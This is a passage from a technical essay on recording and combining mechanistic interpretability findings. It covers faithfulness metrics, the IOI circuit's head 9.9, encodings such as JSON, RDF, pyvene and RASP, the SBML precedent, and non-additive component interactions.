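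Two precautions reduce this problem. The first is to test the map on new names, which can expose some memorised solutions, since the map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. The second is to use only linear maps. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, though researchers who look mostly for linear variables are likely to miss non-linear ones.

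*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can mislead. Suppose one neuron determines whether a verb is plural, and another tracks the subject's gender but has no effect on the output. A map can select the direction halfway between them. If the source exceeds the base by 2 on the gender neuron and matches it on the plural neuron, swapping activations along that direction adds 1 to both. The plural neuron might then go from −0.4 to 0.6 and change the verb, which makes it look as if gender controls plurality.

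An IIA score should come with the type and size of the map, how the test inputs differed from the training inputs, and the score the same procedure gets on a network with random weights.

### How the settings change a faithfulness score

Faithfulness scores look comparable, but they depend heavily on how researchers run the test. CircuitKIT's score for the refusal circuit, for instance, turned negative when Seth and colleagues ablated the rest of the network instead of patching it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reran the test of the IOI circuit with different settings:

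| What changed | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections at specific token positions, not whole heads | From 87% in the original test to a median well over 100% |
| Use more prompts to calculate the average activations | Rises steadily |

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This isn't a better result, because it implies that the omitted connections normally weaken that preference. It is a particular concern because the test at specific positions best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* suggests that they might have included different connections if they had seen such scores. The settings can therefore affect which circuit gets published, as well as its score.

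The choice of metric can even reverse the sign of an effect. In this invented example, an intervention leaves the logit for "Mary" unchanged but alters two others:

| | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit of "the" | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 24% |
| After | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 51% |

The intervention raised the probability of Mary but reduced the logit difference between Mary and John, so the model became worse at telling them apart. Only the logit difference measures performance on the IOI task. Lan and colleagues describe a similar case in a hypothetical audit of a medical model, where components that seem to identify urgent patients have little effect on the choice between "urgent" and "non-urgent".

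Circuits found with different settings might still reflect the same mechanism, but this can't be assumed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. It also describes earlier work in which circuits with different structures did implement the same computation.

### The dispute over group operations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One example is the set of ways to shuffle some cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Researchers have trained small networks to predict the result of combining two elements, then tried to work out how the networks do it.

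In *A Toy Model of Universality*, published in 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that the networks use representations, which assign each element g a matrix ρ(g) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On this account, the network converts a and b into matrices and multiplies them. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

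A year later, Stander, Yu and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They argued that the neurons sort elements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks defined by a smaller group inside the main one. In their account, the network finds the answer by combining many coset memberships, without multiplying matrices.

Both papers had passed peer review. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues then brought the two accounts into one framework in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. According to Lan and colleagues, both accounts were partly correct, but differences in experimental method had made them incomparable.

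The same observation can fit both accounts, as the shuffles of three cards show. Each shuffle can be written as a 3 × 3 matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if it moves card j to position i. The entry in row 1, column 3 is 1 for the two of the six shuffles that move card 3 to position 1. Those two shuffles are also a coset of the smaller group that leaves card 3 in place. A neuron that tracks this entry therefore encodes both part of a matrix and membership in a coset, so correlating its activations with the matrix cannot decide between the accounts. The accounts differ on what the network does next with such neurons, so the useful evidence comes from intervening on what it computes from them.

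Some of the fields discussed above would have made the mismatch easier to see:

- **The high-level model, as code.** The two algorithms give the same outputs but have different internal variables, and a program could list the interventions on which they disagree.
- **The map from variables to neurons.** This would show when both papers assigned different variables to the same kind of neuron.
- **The type of evidence for each step.** A reader could see whether the disputed step rested on correlations, ablations of whole groups of neurons, or a test of the step itself.
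- **The alternatives tested.** An empty field would show that nobody had compared the explanation with its rival.
- **The networks studied.** Different groups, architectures or random seeds could explain a real difference in results.

Records alone wouldn't have settled the dispute, because the reconciliation also required new mathematics. Wu and colleagues used a more demanding test than the earlier papers, turning their explanation into a proof that a network's accuracy is at least some value. A poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Their guarantees were strong for some networks and weak for others, and a record should keep both results.

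### Tracking claims and what they depend on

Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for an auditing system. Its central tool is a graph of claims, in which each claim links to the statements it depends on. A link can point to a single plot instead of a whole paper, and researchers can mark it as weak or strong. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system lowers its rating of the claims that depend on it and alerts the people who follow those claims.

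For the IOI circuit, the claim that 26 heads perform the task would depend partly on the 87% faithfulness score. That score depends on the assumption that average activations are a fair substitute for a missing head. Evidence that the score changes with the ablation method would weaken the assumption, and the graph would show every other claim that relies on it. An ordinary citation can't show this because it doesn't specify which part of a paper a claim relies on.

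Researchers may disagree about what a claim depends on, so the proposal lets each keep a separate view of the graph. The proposal also includes a validity score for each claim, calculated with probabilistic logic. This part is less convincing because the score would depend on weights that somebody has to choose, and a decimal could make a judgement look like a measurement. Lan and colleagues do say that the scores are only suggestions for people to verify.

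The proposal includes a shared protocol with three layers: community rules, a schema that expresses them in a format such as JSON, and software that checks records against the schema. It is a sketch, and the platform doesn't yet have users. The only part tried in the proposal is a small tool that gives a language model a written explanation and asks whether it contains evidence on ten points. A toy explanation of the IOI circuit passed on eight. It lacked evidence of testing several random seeds and of exploring ties during pruning. Ties matter because when two components are equally dispensable, which one is removed first can decide which circuit remains. The tool doesn't check whether the reported evidence is sound. With structured records, ordinary software could do much of the checking for whether evidence is reported, without a language model.

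Lan and colleagues argue for drafting standards even while the field is moving fast, because general methods such as activation patching are likely to last and early drafts help to reveal disagreements. This is a good argument for standardising what authors report, but a weaker one for standardising what counts as a pass, since researchers don't agree on how to ablate a component, let alone on what score is good enough.

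Biology has a precedent for a modest standard that only lists what to report. In 2001, Brazma and colleagues published the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME). Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and the results are hard to interpret without details of the samples and processing. MIAME lists what researchers should report about the experimental design, the array, the samples, the procedure for applying samples to the array, the measurements and the normalisation. It did not prescribe a file format or set a minimum strength for results. Interpretability researchers could agree on a similar list before they settle on an encoding.

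### From evidence to a mechanism

A complete list of settings still doesn't show what conclusion the evidence supports. Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs a logic of inference for this, and they separate several claims that researchers often run together. For head 9.9, they might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for head 9.9 |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The head's output points towards the name it attends to |
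| The model uses it | Path patching changes the logit difference |
| The component has a particular role | It copies nearly every name tested |
| The roles fit together in a particular way | Other heads take over when the name movers are gone |
| The organisation holds elsewhere | GPT-2 medium has a similar circuit, with some differences |

Evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. Hu and colleagues give the example of a brain region in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing it disrupts singing, but permanently damaging it disrupts singing only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't show what the region itself does. The effect of ablating an attention head is also hard to interpret, because later components may partly compensate for the loss.

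Components that don't look essential when tested separately can turn out to matter when tested together. In mice preparing a movement, activity in one half of a cortical area recovered after researchers briefly silenced it. When they silenced both halves, activity didn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. A schema can reflect this by asking authors which of the five claims they are making and by allowing an intervention to have several targets.

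### A minimum evidence list

Many studies won't have run every test, so the list below separates "not tested" from "tested, no effect found", because an empty field could mean either. Null results also need a sample size. For example, when Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the supposed cryptography feature, accuracy on the "keys" prompts fell only from three correct answers out of 45 to two. A record shouldn't present such a small change as evidence that removing the feature reduces accuracy.

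The first four items should be compulsory for any circuit. The others should be compulsory to answer, with "not tested" as a valid answer.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | The behaviour, components and typed edges; which of the five claims the authors make; the high-level model and its map, if there is one |
| Inputs | The prompts and contrasting prompts, how many there are, and how the authors chose them |
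| Metric | The formula, whether higher is better, how the authors averaged it, and the scores of the full model and of guessing |
| Dependencies | The data, code and earlier claims that the finding relies on |
| Interventions | The targets, replacement values and direction, and whether the rest of the network was running |
| Sufficiency | How well the circuit works alone, with the spread across prompts |
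| Necessity | The effect of removing components singly and in groups |
| Baselines | The same analysis on random components and on a network with random weights |
| Stability | Results with other prompts, seeds, metrics and ablation methods |
| Alternatives | Rival circuits or algorithms tested, and how many candidates the search covered |
| Null and contrary results | Each test that found no effect or the opposite effect, with its sample size and uncertainty |

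## Choosing an encoding: tables, graphs, linked data or code

The same evidence can go into a text file, a graph database, a set of linked statements or a script. The choice determines which mistakes software can catch, which questions people can ask and whether anybody can repeat the experiment. Head 9.9 is a good test because some of its results are exact numbers, some are only bounds, and one appears only as a colour in a figure.

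### Head 9.9 as a JSON record

A JSON record is like a table row whose cells can hold further tables. The field names in this one are hypothetical, and the facts come from Wang and colleagues. END is the last token of the prompt, IO is the indirect object, and S is the subject.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "id": "gpt2-small/head-9.9/name-mover",
  "record_version": 1,
  "component": {
    "model": "gpt2-small",
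    "weights_sha256": { "missing": "not_reported" },
    "type": "attention_head",
    "layer": 9, "head": 9, "count_from": 0,
    "token_position": "END"
  },
  "claim": {
    "kind": "role",
    "term": "name_mover",
    "text": "Attends to earlier names and copies the attended name to the output"
  },
  "inputs": {
    "prompts": "IOI sentences from 15 templates",
    "contrast": "Same templates with three unrelated names"
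  },
  "metric": {
    "formula": "logit(IO) - logit(S)",
    "higher_is_better": true,
    "full_model": { "exact": 3.56 },
    "sentences": 100000
  },
  "evidence": [
    { "test": "path_patching",
      "targets": ["9.9"],
      "route": "To the logits, bypassing other heads",
      "replacement": "Activation on the contrast sentence",
      "effect": "large_decrease",
      "value": { "missing": "figure_only" } },
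    { "test": "copy_score",
      "targets": ["9.9"],
      "samples": 1000,
      "value": { "above": 0.95 },
      "average_head": { "below": 0.20 } },
    { "test": "mean_ablation",
      "targets": ["9.6", "9.9", "10.0"],
      "value": { "exact": -5, "unit": "percent" },
      "note": "Backup heads take over" }
  ],
  "depends_on": ["Contrast sentences remove the information the task needs"],
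  "left_open": ["Role of the MLPs"],
  "source": "Wang et al. 2022"
}
```

Each `value` is recorded as exact, a bound or missing, so a program won't treat "above 0.95" as 0.95. The patching effect is missing because the text describes it only as a large drop. The 0.36 in the paper's appendix can't be used instead, because it comes from removing the head inside the isolated circuit. The average attention weight of 0.59 belongs in a separate record about the three name movers.

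A schema can check that `layer` is a whole number, that `term` comes from an agreed list, and that every test has a value or a reason for its absence. It can't check what a value means, so if `accuracy` were the only field, the IOI scores from Wang and colleagues and from Moghadasi and Ghaderi would both pass, although they measure different things. A reader can see the difference in the `formula` field, but a program can only process that field as text.

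Users can easily filter such records, for example to find every head with a copy score above 0.9, but they need custom code to follow a chain of influence through several records. Nobody can rerun the experiment from this file alone, because `route` and `replacement` describe the procedure in words.

### Keeping large arrays outside the record

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which produce 144 × 15 × 15 = 32,400 attention weights for one 15-token sentence. Wang and colleagues used 500 samples to compare attention with copying. If each sample were that long, the weights for all heads would come to 16.2 million numbers, or about 65 megabytes in 32-bit form and considerably more as text. JSON also has no way to write infinity or "not a number", which numerical software often produces.

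The record should instead give the array file's address and checksum (a short code computed from the file's bytes). If somebody replaces the file, the checksum no longer matches and software can warn the reader. The record also needs the array's shape, dimension order and number format, because without them a reader with the right file might still pick out head 9 of the wrong layer.

Neuronpedia's graph schema accepts an address for feature details but has no checksum field, so the evidence behind a published graph can change without any sign in the graph file.

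### As a property graph

A property graph consists of nodes and directed links, both of which can carry named values. In the notation of Cypher, a common query language for such databases, the main claim looks like this:

```
(f:Finding {term: "name_mover", kind: "role"})
(h:Head {model: "gpt2-small", layer: 9, head: 9})
(t:Test {type: "path_patching", effect: "large_decrease"})
(f)-[:ABOUT]->(h)
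(t)-[:SUPPORTS]->(f)
(s:Head {model: "gpt2-small", layer: 8, head: 6})
(s)-[:AFFECTS {via: "query"}]->(h)
```

The last line adds a neighbouring finding, that S-inhibition head 8.6 changes where head 9.9 attends. With the rest of the circuit loaded, one short query can find every head up to three links upstream of 9.9:

```
MATCH (x:Head)-[:AFFECTS*1..3]->(:Head {model: "gpt2-small", layer: 9, head: 9})
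RETURN x
```

It would return the S-inhibition heads, then the duplicate token and induction heads, then the previous token heads. The same question would take several lookups in a folder of JSON files. But two links might come from different prompts, so a path from A to B to C doesn't prove that A affects C.

A graph database guarantees that both ends of a link exist, which JSON Schema can't do by itself. Many databases can also enforce unique identifiers and required properties, though the rules vary between products. A standard property graph can't attach one link to another, so whoever records the finding has to turn the link "8.6 affects 9.9" into a node before linking it to the test that supports it. Like JSON, the graph contains no instructions for a computer to rerun.

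### As linked data

The Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), represents information as statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Subjects and relations normally have web identifiers, so two databases that use the same identifier for head 9.9 can merge their statements without conversion. PROV, which W3C published in 2013, adds a vocabulary for provenance, with terms for entities such as datasets, activities such as experiments, and the agents responsible for them.

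A nanopublication uses RDF to package one small claim with its provenance and details about the record itself. This version leaves out the definitions of the prefixes and a short header:

```
:assertion {
  gpt2s:head-9-9  mi:hasRole  mi:nameMover .
}
:provenance {
  :assertion  prov:wasGeneratedBy  ex:patching-run .
  ex:patching-run  prov:used  ex:ioi-sentences, ex:contrast-sentences ;
                   prov:wasAssociatedWith  ex:wang-et-al .
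}
:pubinfo {
  :nanopub  prov:wasAttributedTo  ex:record-author .
}
```

Separating the last two parts is useful when somebody converts an old paper. Wang and colleagues get credit for the experiment, and whoever wrote the record is responsible for any mistakes in it.

SHACL, W3C's language for checking RDF, can require every assertion to have a source. PROV has its own consistency rules. For example, an experiment can't use a dataset before the dataset exists. If a set of contrast sentences turns out to contain an error, users can search several databases at once for every claim that relied on those sentences. The provenance shows what an experiment used, but not how to run the experiment unless it also links to a script.

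In RDF, a missing statement means "unknown", so authors have to state "not tested" explicitly. RDF is also verbose. Recording "above 0.95 on 1,000 samples" takes several statements, and storing a 768-number direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream as an ordinary RDF list would take 1,536.

### As an intervention that others can rerun

*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Python library for describing interventions as data. A configuration gives the layer, the component and the type of intervention, and researchers can save and share it online. Wu and colleagues used the library to reproduce the main result of an earlier study of factual recall in about 20 lines of code.

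In this style, the patching test for head 9.9 needs three interventions:

```python
[{"layer": 9,  "component": "head_attention_value_output", "unit": "h.pos"},
 {"layer": 10, "component": "attention_output"},
 {"layer": 11, "component": "attention_output"}]
```

The first swaps in the head's activation from the contrast sentence. The others hold the later attention layers at their normal values, so the change can't reach the output through other heads. Without them, the code would measure the head's total effect, including any compensation by later heads.

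The configuration is still incomplete, because researchers pass the prompts, the token position and the head's number within the layer only at run time. A record also has to save these values and any custom interventions, which the library defines as Python classes outside the configuration.

Code can resolve ambiguities in a written description. In Wu and colleagues' first example, a comment describes the target as the third token in "The capital of Spain is", while the code gives position 3. Another of their examples counts from zero. If this one does too, position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain", and someone who reimplemented the experiment from the comment would change the wrong activation.

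The intervention type also separates observation from causal evidence, because the library has different types for collecting activations and replacing them. When Wu and colleagues looked for gender information in the language model Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe could read it from almost every location with 100% accuracy. Trained interventions on the activations changed the pronoun at far fewer locations.

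Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT can save a larger procedure in one YAML text file, which can specify the model, task, discovery algorithm, tests and later changes to the model. One command runs them all. Their sample file doesn't include a random seed or library version. The missing version could matter soon, because CircuitKIT depends on version 2 of another library and doesn't yet support version 3. Software can check that a saved experiment runs, and users can search its settings, but they can't learn what the result means from either.

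### As a program in RASP

Code can be used to repeat an experiment or to state the algorithm that a researcher thinks the network uses. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces a language called RASP for stating such algorithms. Its `select` operation chooses which positions each position attends to, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions, or copies the value if there is only one.

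The IOI algorithm could look like this:

```
is_name  = tokens in ["Mary", "John"];
earlier  = select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <);
repeated = is_name and selector_width(earlier) > 0;       # second "John"
subject  = aggregate(select(repeated, True, ==), tokens); # "John"
mover    = select(tokens, subject, !=) and select(is_name, True, ==);
answer   = aggregate(mover, tokens);                      # "Mary"
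```

`selector_width` counts the selected positions, so `repeated` is true only for a name that has occurred before. The last two lines correspond to head 9.9 and the other name movers.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that most work on RASP assumes every token can attend to the whole text. In GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A shorter program could mark each name that occurs once and copy it, but checking whether the first "John" is unique would require attending to later tokens. The version above instead detects the repetition at the second "John".

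Anyone can run the program on new sentences, and software can search it for operations such as `aggregate`. But a correct answer doesn't show that GPT-2 works this way. Showing that requires mapping the program to the network's components and intervening on those components. The program also leaves out much of the finding. It has no negative or backup heads, and it gives "Mary" all the attention, whereas the real heads give it only part of theirs.

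Programs are more useful when the mechanism is known. Researchers can compile a RASP program into a transformer to get a network with a known algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists one collection of 121 RASP programs and another of 86 that come with compiled transformers. Designers of a record format could use these to test whether a reader can recover the algorithm from the record.

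In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into a version of RASP that allows uneven attention, then removed the parts that had little effect. For the task of finding the most frequent character, the programs from two networks had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both shrank to equivalent three-line programs.

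They counted a program as successful if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network could handle inputs longer than its training examples, and on 9 of 14 formal languages that met the same condition. They failed on the six tasks and languages where no network could. Unlike most circuits, the programs apply to inputs of any length. But Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could express a whole language model, although one might describe part of it, so for GPT-2 small a program can supplement a record but is unlikely to replace it.

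### What systems biology did

Around 2000, systems biologists had a similar problem, because their simulation programs used different file formats. Developers of several programs created the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML) and released the first version in 2001. An SBML file describes a biological process such as metabolism. It lists compartments (a cell, for example), the kinds of molecule in them, and the reactions between those molecules, usually with a formula for each reaction's rate. Any program that supports the features in the file can build the same equations and simulate them.

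A composition package, released in 2013, lets one model include others. Suppose one submodel produces ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, at rate v₁, and another consumes it at rate v₂. Separately, they have two unrelated variables:

d[ATP]₁/dt = v₁  and  d[ATP]₂/dt = −v₂

Each author can declare a port for ATP, which is a named point where other models may connect. The combined model defines a single ATP species and states that it replaces the species behind both ports. The equation becomes

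d[ATP]/dt = v₁ − v₂

Software can then flatten the result into an ordinary SBML file for programs that don't support the package. Authors can also refer directly to a species inside a submodel without using a port, but the connection breaks if someone renames the species. If a submodel is in a separate file, the package has fields for the file's address and an optional checksum.

A program can't match `atp` in one model to `s7` in another by name, even if both are the same molecule. SBML handles this with RDF annotations that link species to entries in public databases, such as CHEBI:15422 for ATP in a database of small molecules. SBML therefore uses two encodings, XML for equations and RDF for identities.

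SBML needed much more than a specification to be adopted. Its community built a free software library, a validator and a set of test models with known results, elected editors and held regular meetings. The BioModels repository, which opened in 2005, let authors deposit models, and its curators checked whether the models reproduced published results. More than 200 programs came to support the format. Neuronpedia already offers a repository and a validator for interpretability, but the field has no obvious equivalent of the editors, curators or test suite.

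The analogy fails in several places. ATP is the same molecule in every laboratory, whereas a feature exists only in its own dictionary and a head only in its own model. SBML submodels can connect through a few ports, but an attention head writes to the residual stream, which every later layer can read. SBML also describes a model to simulate and mostly leaves experimental evidence to other formats, while evidence is central to an interpretability finding. Interpretability researchers have the advantage that they can run an exact copy of the system they study as often as they like, which makes links to executable code more valuable than in biology.

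### A small core with typed extensions

SBML's current design, from 2010, has a core and optional packages. Each file lists the packages it uses and marks a package as required if ignoring it could change the model's mathematics. A program can safely skip a package that only describes a diagram's layout, but not one that adds submodels.

A format for findings could work the same way. The core would include an identifier, the schema version, the component, the claim, the source and a list of tests. Extensions would add fields for particular components or methods, each with its own schema and version. For example, an extension for features would require a dictionary. Another could mark results from an isolated circuit:

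```json
"extensions": [
  { "name": "isolated_circuit",
    "version": "1.0",
    "must_understand": true,
    "outside_circuit": "mean_ablation" }
]
```

A program that ignored this extension could wrongly treat the appendix result of 0.36 as head 9.9's effect in the full model. If `must_understand` is set to true, a program that doesn't support the extension has to reject the result or warn the user.

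Adding an optional field can be a minor version change, as when Neuronpedia added fields for attention features. Changing a field's meaning or making it compulsory should be a major one, and every file should state which version of the format it follows. Records need versions too, so an author who corrects a record should publish a new version that links to the old one. Anyone who relied on the original can then still see it.

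CircuitKIT suggests a way to manage new extensions. It labels six discovery algorithms, tested on four model families, "stable" and seven others, tested only on GPT-2 and the IOI task, "research". Contributors can register a method without changing the core, and the maintainers promote methods as evidence accumulates. One benchmark task started as about fifty lines of added code and later became a built-in option.

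### Whether it is too early

Lan and colleagues expect general methods to last. They also argue against delay, because interpretability research may become too large and varied to organise later. They want standards that people can revise continually, and they say nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested it in practice.

The gap in head 9.9's record supports their case. The researchers must have had the exact patching effect when they drew the figure, and a format with a field for it could have preserved it with almost no extra work.

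The argument for waiting is that interpretability's units and methods keep changing. A format designed in 2022 around attention heads would have had no field for a dictionary of learned features. One designed for sparse autoencoders might have tied each feature to a single layer, which doesn't work for cross-layer transcoders. In 2026 Neuronpedia's menu marked Jacobian Lens, Natural Language Autoencoders and Assistant Axis as new tools. A standard could also discourage work that doesn't fit its fields, and somebody would have to convert old records after every major revision.

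These changes mostly affect component descriptions. An ablation still needs targets, replacement values, prompts and a metric, whether it removes a head or a feature. It therefore makes sense to standardise experiment descriptions now and leave component types and role names to extensions. SBML developed in a similar order, and its composition package came twelve years after its first version.

JSON is the most practical format for the core, because interpretability tools already use it and authors can read it. It can also be combined with the other encodings. JSON-LD, another W3C standard, turns JSON into RDF by mapping field names to web identifiers. Software can load the same records into a graph database, and each record can link to a script by address and checksum. The scores below, from 1 (poor) to 5 (good), are judgements of how well each encoding would work on its own.

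| Encoding | Expressiveness | Standardisation | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON with a schema | 3: fits most single findings, but chains across records are awkward | 4: tools are common and a schema can require fields, though authors must still agree on terms | 3: keeps settings, bounds and missing values, but describes procedures in words |
| Property graph | 4: suits circuits and networks of evidence, but needs extra nodes for claims about links | 2: authors choose their own property names, and validation rules vary between databases | 3: holds much the same details as JSON, but makes links from different experiments look equivalent |
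| Linked data | 4: can represent almost any claim and its source, at the cost of many statements | 4: has shared identifiers and a provenance vocabulary, but no agreed terms for interpretability | 3: preserves provenance well, but handles arrays badly and can't rerun anything |
| Code | 2: pyvene covers interventions and RASP covers algorithms, but neither covers the whole finding | 2: depends on particular libraries and their versions | 4 for a complete script, which can repeat the experiment; 2 for a RASP program, which omits uneven attention and backup heads |

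## Combining findings from separate studies

A researcher can combine records in four ways: by pooling several records about one component, joining circuits that share components, chaining two circuits so that one supplies the other's input, or transferring a finding to another model. In each case, a program can check some conditions from the records, but others need a new experiment.

| Operation | Example | A program can check | Needs an experiment |
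|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Two records about head 9.9 | Whether the component, prompts, metric and replacement activations match | Whether the head works the same way on other prompts |
| Join | The IOI circuit and a circuit for another task | Whether the model weights match, and which components appear in both | Whether shared components play the same role, and how their effects combine |
| Chain | "Dallas" to "Texas", then "Texas" to "Austin" | Whether one circuit ends at the component and token position where the other starts | Whether a change at the start reaches the end |
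| Transfer | Name movers in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium | Whether somebody has recorded a correspondence, and its score | Whether the counterpart has the same effect |

The program's checks can rule out a bad combination, but they can't confirm a good one. The main reason is that components interact.

### Why effects do not add

In this invented example, a model has two backup heads, P and Q. A researcher removes them singly and together.

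| Heads removed | Logit difference | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 0 |
| P | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Q | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 2.4 |

If one study reported the result for P and another the result for Q, adding the two would predict a performance loss of 0.5 from removing both heads. The actual loss is 2.4, because each head compensates when only the other is removed. The difference of 1.9 is the interaction between them.

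Adding the separate effects also fails when heads are restored rather than removed. With both heads removed, restoring P alone gains 2.1 and restoring Q alone gains 2.2, for a sum of 4.3, but restoring both gains only 2.4. No single number per head gives the right total for both removal and restoration, so a record has to store the joint result.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call a group of inputs an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the output, an AND gate if all of them are required, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. Damaging a normal run and restoring a corrupted one miss different components, so they do both and compare the results. Links found only by damaging belong to AND gates, links found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and links found by both belong to ADDER gates. The thresholds for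 the two runs must be comparable, or some ADDER links will be misclassified.

A faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so two studies can publish circuits with different backups and both be right. This is more likely because most discovery methods only damage normal runs. Real components rarely fit a gate exactly (removing P or Q does reduce performance), so the record should keep the measurements as well as the gate type.

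### Backup behaviour in real models

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed an attention layer, a later layer appeared to compensate. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the output poorly predicted the effect of removing it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation for many heads in the later layers of several models, though removing a head still had a small effect.

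For IOI, *Copy Suppression* found that 39% of the recovery after the name movers are removed comes from negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 having a weaker negative effect. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism, so a program shouldn't pool both kinds of head under the term "backup".

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components don't switch on in response to damage. They were already opposing the upstream component, and removing it releases that opposition. The researchers describe each intervention by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the upstream signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value from a prompt with the opposite answer. The contribution of a downstream component r to the right answer is then roughly

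E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where own_r is its contribution at λ = 0 and γ_r is its sensitivity to the upstream signal. A component with a negative γ_r is a "counterweight".

Suppose own_r is 1.0 and γ_r is −1.5. The component contributes −0.5 in a normal run, 1.0 when the upstream signal is neutral, and 2.5 when it is reversed. A study that neutralised the signal would report a rise of 1.5, and one that reversed it would report 3.0. Both results lie on the same line, although the two records seem to conflict. Ordinary ablations also fall on this scale, at a dose that varies from prompt to prompt. If records included the dose, a program could pool results that it would otherwise have to keep separate.

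Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models). In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

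The researchers present this as the single explanation for self-repair, which seems premature because three of the ten IOI heads don't fit it. They also chose the 81 directions for their links to words about truth and falsity. The response levels off beyond a full reversal, and a linear response to one upstream component doesn't show that the effects of two can be added together. In models with two main sources of the true-or-false signal, slightly weakening both affected the downstream components more than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone, because the source left intact still carried part of the signal.

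### When feature effects nearly add

Interactions aren't always large. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured them for features in one dictionary at a time. A dictionary rebuilds activations by adding up its features, but later layers are non-linear, so the features' effects on the output may not be additive.

For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position and removed 384 random subsets of them. They used 256 subsets to fit a prediction and the other 128 to test it. The simplest prediction gives each feature one effect and adds these up:

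g(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ

where S is the set of features left in place and the sum runs over its members. A pairwise prediction adds a term θᵢⱼ for every two features in S. Ma and colleagues then calculated the share of the variation in the output that the best additive prediction can't explain. For the invented heads P and Q, that share would be 24%.

For real features it was often much smaller, though it was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour. In Mistral-7B, the median for subject-verb agreement was about 2%, compared with 12% for random rotations of the same directions. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additive predictions ranked the unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised the correlation to 0.996.

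The effects of combining steering features were less predictable. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The additive prediction had a rank correlation of only 0.587 with the results. Including pairwise terms raised it to 0.779, but 39% of the variation remained unexplained.

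Adding up effects may therefore give a reasonable first estimate for removing active features from one layer, but a poor one for steering. These experiments also don't cover features from different layers or dictionaries, which is the usual case when combining separate studies. Recording pairwise effects is practical for small groups, since 16 features have 120 pairs and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 325.

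### One head with different inputs

Pooling records about the same component carries a risk, even though it looks like the safest operation, because a component such as head 9.9 can do the same job for different reasons. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that the model answered correctly. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, each with the names in two orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer, Mary, is the first name, and swapping the first two names makes it the second.

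The similarity between two circuits was the share of links they had in common, where a link counted as common only if it carried the same signal in both. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clearly separate clusters, one for each order. Head 9.9 appeared in both clusters, but the combined signals steering its attention had a negative cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions.

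When the answer came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 detected that mark. This can't work when the answer comes first, and in those cases the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the clusters.

Two records of head 9.9 copying the name it attends to can therefore be pooled across both orders, but records of why it attends to that name can't, because averaging the two signals would partly cancel them and the result would describe neither mechanism.

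Which differences between prompts matter also depends on the model. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence, not by the order of the names. The circuits in mGPT, a multilingual model, clustered first by name order and then by language; they shared many components but used different signals. Nobody can list in advance every property of a prompt that might matter, so a record should link to the prompts themselves as well as describe them.

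### Why attribution graphs cannot be summed

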